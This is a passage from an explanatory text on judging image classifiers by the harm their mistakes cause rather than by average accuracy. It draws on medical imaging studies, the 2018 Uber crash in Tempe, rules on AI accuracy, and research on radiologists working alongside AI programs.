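| 500 (perfect ranking) | 0% | 500 |
| 400 | 1.1% | 600 |
| 150 | 3.9% | 850 |
| 50 (no better than chance) | 5.0% | 950 |

All four classifiers are 95% accurate when they answer everything. When they can abstain, the second makes fewer than a third as many mistakes as the third.

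The curve still doesn't show which kinds of mistake remain. Suppose that in 400 of the 500 mistakes the classifier confuses similar dogs, with low confidence, and in the other 100 it labels a toothbrush "baseball bat" with high confidence. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers could remove all the dog mistakes and none of the toothbrush ones. The error would fall from 5% to 1.1%, but every remaining mistake would be one people would not make. To detect this, testers need to sort the mistakes by kind before they draw the curve.

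### Confidence after a distribution shift

Confidence is most likely to be low when the training pictures were ambiguous. If huskies and malamutes look alike in training, training heavily penalizes a network that is certain of "husky" each time the answer is "malamute". This lowers its confidence on pictures that people also find hard. Training does not do this for kinds of picture that were absent from the training data.

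The cow and camel example from the discussion of shortcuts shows what can happen when the pictures change. The background matches the animal 95% of the time in the original location, but only half the time in the new one. The table compares a network that uses only the background with one that also uses the animal's shape. Both withhold answers when their confidence is below 0.9.

| | Background only | Background and shape |
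|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, home | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error, new place | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Share answered, home | 100% | 86% |
| Share answered, new place | 100% | 50% |
| Error on those answered, home | 5% | 0.6% |
| Error on those answered, new place | 50% | 10% |

Both networks are perfectly calibrated in the original setting and very badly calibrated in the new one. The second network's confidence drops to 0.68 when shape and background disagree, so withholding its low-confidence answers removes most of its mistakes. The share of answers withheld also rises from 14% to 50%, which an operator would notice without knowing the right answers. The first network's confidence is 0.95 for every answer, so it gives no warning of mistakes.

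Confidence scores can therefore expose a shortcut when the network has also learned a cue that contradicts it. They are much less likely to do so when the shortcut predicted the label almost perfectly in training, as in the early COVID-19 collections.

Objects outside the list of classes are another difficult case. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 2,000 photographs of such objects, called ImageNet-O, choosing ones that a ResNet-50 confidently put in one of its own classes. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not on the list, although triceratops is. They mixed these with ordinary ImageNet pictures and ranked them all by the classifier's confidence, lowest first. On their measure of how well the ranking puts the unlisted objects first, a perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one about 17%. ResNet-152 scored 18.0% and DeiT-base 24.8%.

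The selection makes these photographs the worst cases, so confidence scores would do better on a random sample of unlisted objects. But the photographs were chosen to mislead one network, and the other networks' confidence scores also barely separated them from listed objects. Giving a ResNet an extra component trained specifically to estimate confidence did not help, and it scored 14.3%.

The confidence figures here come from networks dating from 2021 or earlier, and newer models could do much better or worse. Multimodal models write an answer instead of scoring every class on a list, so researchers must first decide what to measure as confidence. With any model, a confidence threshold that works on one hospital's scans may fail on another's. Before relying on a model to abstain when its confidence is low, a hospital would need to test it on its own labelled scans and examine the mistakes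 above the threshold as well as count them.

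## From average accuracy to expected harm

A hospital that has sorted a classifier's mistakes still has to decide how much each kind matters. One way is to give every kind of mistake a cost, multiply the cost by how often the mistake occurs, and add up the results. The total is the *expected harm* per image:

$$H = \sum_i \sum_j P_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of all images that belong to class *i* and receive the answer *j*, and $C_{ij}$ is the harm caused by that answer for that class, which is zero when the answer is correct. The shares come from a confusion matrix, but the harms have to come from someone who knows what happens after the classifier answers. Mistaking class *i* for class *j* can be more or less harmful than the reverse, whereas the distance between two classes in a tree is the same in both directions.

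If every mistake counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is the error rate. Anyone who picks the most accurate classifier is therefore assuming that all mistakes are equally bad.

### A more accurate classifier that does more harm

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 images show a danger, such as a tumour. A missed danger costs 500 and any other mistake costs 1. Two new classifiers, A and B, give these results:

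| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 98% |
| Missed dangers (500 each) | 2 | 40 |
| Other mistakes (1 each) | 298 | 160 |
| Total cost | 1,298 | 20,160 |

B makes a third fewer mistakes than A but does more than 15 times as much harm.

The figure of 500 is a judgement, and people could reasonably argue for 50 or 5,000. Either would leave the ranking unchanged, because A does less harm whenever a missed danger is more than about 3.6 times as harmful as another mistake. The ranking is more sensitive to how common dangers are. If each classifier still missed the same share of dangers and made other mistakes at the same rate, B would become the better choice once fewer than about 1 in 13,600 images showed a danger, because the harm from A's extra false alarms would then outweigh the benefit of the extra dangers it caught.

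The harm each mistake causes should also affect which answer a classifier gives. Most classifiers output the class with the highest confidence, which minimises harm only if all mistakes are equally harmful. Suppose that a classifier must choose between "danger" and "safe", that wrongly answering "safe" does 500 units of harm and wrongly answering "danger" does 1, and that *p* is its well-calibrated confidence in "danger". The expected harm is 500*p* for answering "safe" and 1 − *p* for answering "danger", so "danger" is the better answer whenever *p* exceeds 1/501, or about 0.002. Few test sets contain enough images to check whether two in a thousand images given a confidence of 0.002 really show a danger.

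A model that ranks cases well can still detect them poorly if its cut-off is badly placed. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* compared commercial models on X-rays, and GPT-5.4 had the best area under the curve (AUC). But its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was very low, so it would make a poor detector on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught most cases but raised many false alarms.

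Accuracy is most misleading when the danger is rare. In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) tested a program that looks for cancer in three-dimensional mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it for sale in 2023. They ran it on 163,449 screening exams from four hospitals. Of the exams they scored, 1,368 (0.84%) showed a cancer that the original screening had found. The program classified 92.7% of the scored exams correctly. A program that always answered "no cancer" would have been correct on 99.2% of them while missing every cancer.

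### Patients hidden in an average

The formula assigns the same harm to every image in a cell of the confusion matrix, but two patients with the same diagnosis can face very different levels of danger. Suppose that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain and 20% have had no treatment. A detector misses 10% of the treated patients and 50% of the untreated ones. Its overall miss rate is 18%, which looks tolerable for a first check. If missing a treated patient causes 5 units of harm and missing an untreated one causes 500, the missed untreated patients account for more than 99% of the harm.

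Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found almost exactly this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They use *hidden stratification* to mean unrecognised subgroups within a labelled class, which can affect a classifier's performance and patients' outcomes. They tried three ways of finding such subgroups.

The most direct way to find subgroups where a classifier does badly is to choose the subgroups in advance and have an expert label the test images. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures used to test a network trained to detect such fractures. The network caught 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of fractures in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of subtle ones. Neck fractures made up 13% of the total but more than half of the roughly 12 that the network missed. This approach can find problems only in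 subgroups that someone thought to label.

An expert can instead look through the mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist who reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without. A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. About 80% of the cases had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

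(The three AUCs do not quite fit together. If the paper had compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, the overall figure would be about 0.91. It probably used different comparison images for each group, which makes the size of the gap less certain than its direction.)

The method that takes the least work is to let a program search for groups of images with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the X-rays by the numbers in the network's last layer before softmax, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person comparing them might well have spotted the problem. The same method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where it did not separate the subgroups that a radiologist had found. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities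 in Clinical AI* (2026) applied a newer search of this kind to a detector of enlarged hearts, after comparisons by recorded attributes such as demographics had shown only slight differences.

Later work on chest drains gives mixed results. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large medical networks by training a simple linear classifier on their outputs. When the lung collapse was small and there was no drain, every model did no better than guessing. But *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested another network in a similar way on NIH X-rays with collapses of all sizes, and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Drains mislead some models more than others, and they seem to matter most when the collapse is small.

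### When a model misses a whole diagnosis

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five multimodal models that anyone can download. They asked yes-or-no questions about seven findings on NIH X-rays, with 432 positive and 432 negative images for each finding and the same mix for every age group and sex. The table shows four of the models. (The fifth answered "no" to nearly everything.)

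| Model | Accuracy over all findings (%) | Collapsed lungs detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8 | 37.7 |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0 | 67.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8 | 0 |

A reader could tell from accuracy alone that the two models that detected nothing were poor, since guessing would score 50% on this test. Accuracy was less useful for comparing the other two, because MedGemma scored almost 8 points higher than Lingshu but missed 269 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu missed 142.

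Which of these two models would do less harm depends on where a hospital uses it. On a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined every collapsed lung, Lingshu missed 14% of cases and raised false alarms on 25% of the other X-rays. MedGemma missed 53% and raised false alarms on 5%. If 1% of a hospital's patients have a collapsed lung, Lingshu does less harm only if one miss is worse than about 51 false alarms. In the test, where half the X-rays were positive, it does less harm as long as a miss is more than about half as bad as a false alarm.

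The failing models' answers gave no sign that they might be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL's confidence on questions about collapsed lungs averaged 97.6%, although half of its answers were wrong. It would describe what a collapsed lung looks like and then answer that the X-ray did not show one. Rewording the question did not help, and a version with ten times as many weights detected only 19 of the 432 cases. Kale and Bajwa could still recover the diagnosis from the models' internal values with a simple classifier, so the networks had picked up some evidence of the disease that their answers did not reflect.

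None of these models is a cleared medical device, but Brown-Mulry and colleagues provide better evidence about one that is. The breast cancer detection program they studied performed similarly across race, ethnicity and age, but it caught 82% of invasive cancers and only 55% of non-invasive ones. It also did worse on cancers that appear as tiny calcium deposits, catching 66%. The non-invasive cancers it missed most often are less dangerous because they have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Its overall miss rate of 27% therefore implies less harm than the same rate would in a program that missed both kinds equally often. The program's maker, Lunit, helped to fund the study and employs some of its authors, though the results are not especially favorable to the program.

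A classifier that ranks patients equally well in two groups can still miss a larger share of cases in one of them when both groups share a threshold. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) estimated how likely each patient was to have a condition before the X-ray. For collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.86 in the quarter of patients least likely to have one and 0.84 in the quarter most likely. But with one threshold for everyone, the classifier caught about 27% of cases in the least likely quarter and 60% in the most likely. These figures are rough because there were few cases, though the difference is statistically significant. So the classifier helped least with the patients whose doctors had the least reason to suspect a collapsed lung.

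Such gaps vary greatly in size between tasks. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the share of eye disease that a classifier missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, but by 3 points between men and women. In a test on skin images, the gaps were smaller than 2 points.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose that a classifier passes a test without a single serious failure. If its true rate of serious failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent images is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that leaves only a 5% chance of such a clean result:

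$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test on 50,000 images with no serious failures therefore cannot rule out a serious failure rate of 60 per million. At that rate, a system that classifies a million images a day would fail seriously 60 times daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need 3 million images without a serious failure. One such failure in *n* images raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

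For missed dangers, *n* is the number of images that show a danger, which is usually far smaller than the test set. Classifier A missed 2 of 100 dangers, so its true miss rate could be about 6%. Its expected harm over 10,000 images could then be around 3,400 instead of 1,298. That is still much less than B's, but 100 dangers are too few to measure A's miss rate well.

Testing each subgroup separately leaves even fewer cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a large medical study of 45,602 women, found no notable differences between subgroups, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Even if a classifier caught all the cancers in a subgroup with 300, its true miss rate there could be 1%. The subgroup screened on Siemens machines had 35 cancers, so a classifier that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of about 8%.

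The images also have to be independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives 300 images, all showing nearly the same scene. A classifier that gets the first frame right will probably get most of the others right too, so the video is closer to one test than to 300.

Even the 3/*n* guarantee fails under distribution shift, because it assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images. Suppose that 1% of the images in use are of a kind missing from the test. As far as the test shows, the classifier could fail on all of them, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 60 per million to about 10,000 per million. Adding more test images of the old kind would not lower it.

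A threshold can also fail when the data shift. In the FDA's validation data, the breast program had an AUC of 0.93, caught 86% of cancers and raised false alarms on 16% of healthy exams. In the hospitals' records, its AUC was 0.91, but it caught only 73% of cancers and raised false alarms on 7% of healthy exams. The program still ranked patients nearly as well, but its fixed threshold had become stricter in effect, probably because the two sets of patients differed.

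### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is one of the most detailed public records of how wrong labels can contribute to a death.

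The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system. The system combined data from eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to help predict where the object would go. For example, it normally predicted that an object labelled as a vehicle would follow its lane, but it treated an "other" object as stationary.

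The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
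| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the system discarded its record of where Herzberg had been and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. If it had kept the record, it might have predicted her path correctly even with the wrong label. Uber later changed this part of the design.

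At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. To stop in time, it would have had to brake at roughly 8 metres per second squared, but Uber had limited the system to 7. If it had started braking 2.5 seconds before impact, about 4 metres per second squared would have been enough. A correct prediction just over a second earlier could therefore have saved Herzberg's life.

Several other design decisions contributed to the crash. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's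 movements, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, which the NTSB gives as the main reason the system never labelled Herzberg correctly. More training images alone would not necessarily have closed this gap in the specification.

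The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for 5 of the last 6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and poor oversight by the state. So the death can't be attributed to an image classifier alone, and most of the labels in the table came from lidar data, not photographs.

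The case shows why the harm a mistake does depends on the rest of the system. A per-image accuracy score would count each "bicycle" label as one mistake, whether or not the next image received the same wrong label. In this car, repeatedly changing the label was more dangerous than keeping one wrong label. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's estimate that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber made that estimate for an accident its engineers already knew about.

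Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times before the crash, and those trips had not revealed the danger. Even if the trips had been independent and the software had never changed, 50,000 trips without a death would have been consistent with a rate of 60 deaths per million trips.

### How far accuracy is a good guide

Accuracy is still useful evidence. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted images. Models that were more accurate on the familiar images were also more accurate on the shifted ones, and the relationship was strong across different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It held for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and computer-generated objects in different poses. Together with the finding that severe mistakes make up a smaller share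 of errors in more accurate models, this is a good reason to prefer a much more accurate model.

The relationship helps rank models but does not guarantee that any of them is good enough. On ImageNetV2, even the best networks lost about 11 points of top-1 accuracy. An engineer can use the trend to predict the loss for a new model, but only after someone has labelled shifted images and tested other models on them. Such tests may not exist for an unfamiliar hospital or road.

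Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The tissue result is an important exception because a reliable trend would be most valuable in medicine. It is consistent with the results for the pneumonia detectors, where recognising the hospital raised scores on images from the hospitals where they were trained but not on images from Indiana.

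Even a perfect correlation would only relate one average to another. A and B differ by one point of accuracy, and a buyer cannot use a trend across hundreds of models to work out whether A or B misses 40 dangers. In Kale and Bajwa's test, accuracy separated the two better models from the two useless ones but ranked the better two in the wrong order for collapsed lungs. Accuracy works well for making a shortlist, but a buyer needs counts of each harmful mistake to choose from it.

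The other argument in favour of accurate machines is that people also cause harm. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died in crashes on American roads in 2018 and that most of these deaths could be linked directly to human error. A car that made some bizarre mistakes but killed half as many people would be an improvement. The expected-harm formula supports this argument because it counts the harm from a mistake in the same way whether or not a person would have made it.

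Showing that a particular machine does less harm is much harder. Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles in 2018, and about one person died for every 90 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule, an automated car would have to cover about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills people less often than human drivers do. Uber's 50,000 trips around the Tempe loop add up to about 560,000 miles. Developers can learn faster by counting minor crashes or by testing dangerous situations in simulation, but then they have to assume that the results predict deaths.

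The comparison with people also has to be fair. In the breast-screening study, the program flagged 33 of 105 cancers that came to light within a year after doctors had read the scans as negative. This suggests that it could catch some cancers that doctors miss. But normal screening had already found all 1,368 cancers used to measure the program's recall. Doctors' recall on those cancers is therefore 100% by definition, so the study cannot show whether the program or the doctors would do less harm overall.

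### What rules require beyond accuracy

Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, makers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy they used. Systems should also cope with errors and faults and be protected against attacks, including adversarial examples.

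Lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

The article gives no number for an "appropriate" level, which is reasonable for a law that covers very different products. It also does not require makers to report expected harm or to choose a measure that reveals rare but serious mistakes. A maker could report a classifier's average accuracy truthfully and still leave a buyer unable to tell A from B, although the Act's separate duties on risk management should make that harder. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

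In the United States, the FDA has written about medical AI in more detail but finalized less. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft of nonbinding recommendations. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *AI as health care* that the draft encourages makers to explain how the model is built, test it on representative groups of patients, address bias early and monitor the device after sale for *drift*, a gradual change in its performance. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its publication plans.

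*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls tests on subgroups an important requirement for FDA approval. It adds that a test set must record details such as the scanner and the patient's background, because otherwise nobody can separate the subgroups afterwards. Such records would not have revealed the chest-drain problem unless someone had thought to include the drains.

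*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's final guidance on updates, covers plans in which a maker describes future changes to a device, and how it will test them, before making them. These plans matter for error profiles because an update can raise accuracy while introducing new mistakes. The ImageNet network Greedy Soups, for example, missed pictures that the weaker ViT-3B had got right. A maker that compared only average accuracy would not see the new mistakes, and one update could introduce them at every hospital that uses the device.

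ISO 21448 is the technical standard for road vehicles that most closely matches this problem. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in the designers' specification and working components that do not perform well enough. The Tempe crash involved both. The designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system kept changing its label for Herzberg. It reported no sensor or system failure, so an engineer looking only for broken parts would have found nothing wrong.

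*Road vehicles*, SIS's Swedish edition of ISO 21448, says the standard covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, but not cyberattacks or the faults covered by another standard, ISO 26262. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 evaluate the remaining risk before they recommend a release, then keep watching for new problems once the vehicles are on the road. This monitoring is the only part of the process that can catch a kind of image that no one included in the tests. The standard offers guidance and a framework for arguing that a vehicle is safe, so each maker still has to decide and defend how much risk is reasonable. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

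## Second readers, human-AI teams and many copies of one model

When a person and a classifier make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. Suppose a radiologist is wrong on 10% of images and a model on 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of images. If the model errs only on images that the radiologist also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%, and the radiologist can't catch any of the model's mistakes.

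These are the lowest error rates the pair could reach, and reaching them requires settling every disagreement correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the two disagree on 14% of images, with only the radiologist wrong on 9.5% and only the model wrong on 4.5%. If the model is wrong only on images the radiologist also gets wrong, they disagree on just 5%. The table shows the final error rate for several ways of settling disagreements, assuming nobody notices when both are wrong.

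| How staff settle disagreements | Error, independent mistakes | Error, model's mistakes all among the radiologist's |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 0.5% | 5% |
| Correctly 80% of the time | 3.3% | 6% |
| By tossing a coin | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Always for the model | 5% | 5% |
| Always for the radiologist | 10% | 10% |

When mistakes are independent, always siding with the model settles 68% of the disagreements correctly, so staff have to settle more than 68% correctly for the pair to beat the model alone. At any given staff success rate above one half, the pair is more accurate with the model whose mistakes are independent, but staff also have nearly three times as many disagreements to settle.

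If two readers give different wrong answers, they still disagree, so the image gets another look. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, because two readers who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

### Combining answers with a formula

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out when a person and a network make a better pair than two people or two networks. They took 1,200 ImageNet pictures from 16 everyday classes and distorted each at four strengths. The 145 participants gave 28,997 answers and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-161, classified the same pictures, some after extra training on the distortions.

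The people never saw the networks' answers. A statistical model combined the two afterwards, using pictures with known labels to learn how far to trust each. It assumes that every observer forms a hidden score for each label, and that the right label usually scores higher. Let *d* be the size of that advantage in standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between two observers' scores once the right label is taken into account. The accuracy of a pair then rises with a single number *r*. For a person and a machine, for two people and for two machines, it is

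$$r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{d_H^2 + d_M^2 - 2\rho_{HM}\,d_H d_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}, \qquad r_{HH} = d_H\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{HH}}}, \qquad r_{MM} = d_M\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{MM}}}$$

The mixed pair does best when $r_{HM}$ is larger than the other two. This is more likely when people resemble one another and so do machines, because a second observer of the same type then adds little.

The experiment found a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, even though the networks had different designs. On some pictures, at least four of the five networks were wrong, while all six people who saw them answered correctly and with high confidence. On others, the networks did well and at most one person in six was right.

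A mixed pair does better than two people or two machines only if the person and the machine are about equally good. For one prediction, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. With those values, the machine's *d* must be between about 0.79 and 1.39 times the person's. If the same correlations held for a choice between two labels, and the person were right 80% of the time, the machine would have to be right between about 75% and 88% of the time. If the machine were also right 80% of the time, the pair would reach about 85%, compared with 82% or 83% for two people. Even with no correlation between person and machine, the pair would reach only 88%.

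Within that range, a network that is worse than a person can help more than a second person would, though AlexNet was often too weak to do so.

On the most distorted pictures, the mixed pairs got 63.6% right when the formula used only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used both observers' confidence and a record of which classes each tended to confuse. A hospital would need such records from its own cases to do the same. The experiment used distorted photographs, and its networks were several years old by 2022, so the general condition is more likely than the particular correlations to carry over to current systems.

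### The MASAI trial

Many European breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could take over part of that work. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported its main screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

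In the AI-supported group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were instructed to read the images first and turn on the marks only at the end. They were also told to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

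The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
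|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial did establish that AI-supported reading was not much worse on interval cancers. The data ruled out an increase of more than 18%, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20%.

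The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI-supported reading and 93 without it. AI-supported reading therefore found 76 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 interval cancers, if it prevented any. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Many were small invasive tumours that the next screening might have caught at a later stage, and finding those early could help the patient. Others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, each group had only three cases of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancer, the kind most likely to lead to needless treatment. The higher sensitivity does not show whether the extra cancers would have caused harm, because sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and any extra cancer found at screening raises it.

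The radiologists used their own judgement and recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scores were in the highest group. Recalling all of them would have added several hundred false alarms. This is good evidence that a hospital can benefit from a program that makes mistakes of its own, if people can recognise those mistakes.

MASAI tested the procedure as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the choice of which examinations got two readers. It also used only one AI program and one make of mammography machine, in a country with a low recall rate. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI in 2026 as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

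Invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, went against the trend. AI-supported reading found 31 of them and standard reading found 40. The numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance, but an earlier Spanish study had found the same pattern. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the program gives lobular cancers lower scores, but cite another study that did not support this.

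### Advice that people follow or ignore

Radiologists who have seen a program's answer are no longer independent of it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* describes three uses of such a program, which differ in how much it can sway a reader: as an independent reader, to sort examinations by risk before anyone reads them, or to advise radiologists before they decide. Sorting may change how readily a radiologist suspects cancer, because cancer is more common among high-risk examinations. Advice involves the most interaction between radiologist and program. MASAI combined sorting with advice. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the program's results, and any examination that it scored above a threshold went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. According to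 *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), this arrangement outperformed conventional double reading.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and others measured how bad advice from a program can affect radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks, and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

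This tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily is called *automation bias*, and it can undo the benefit of independent mistakes. The radiologist who errs on 10% of images and the model that errs on 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% if they worked separately. If the radiologist saw the model's answers first and, when those were wrong, did no better than Dratsch's very experienced readers, both would be wrong on 2.7%. At the inexperienced readers' level, the figure would be 4.0%, close to the 5% for a radiologist who always agreed with the model. The wrong suggestions in the experiment were planted, so the results show how much harm a wrong suggestion can do, but not how often a real program would make one.

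The same review reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In pathology, an assistant program improved results overall but led people to repeat its mistakes on hard cases. Advice can also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed a rating because the program had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the program more than their own first judgement.

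People can also give a machine too little weight. In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz gave professional radiologists AI predictions, which did not improve their performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which summarises and partly reanalyses that experiment, calls the pattern *automation neglect*. The same reader can show both automation neglect and automation bias, dismissing a right suggestion in one case and accepting a wrong one in the next.

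People's reliance on a program also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the share of flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all. Mortality did not change. Radiologists may have learned when the program was right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and we cannot tell which from agreement rates alone.

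### Experiments on human-AI teams

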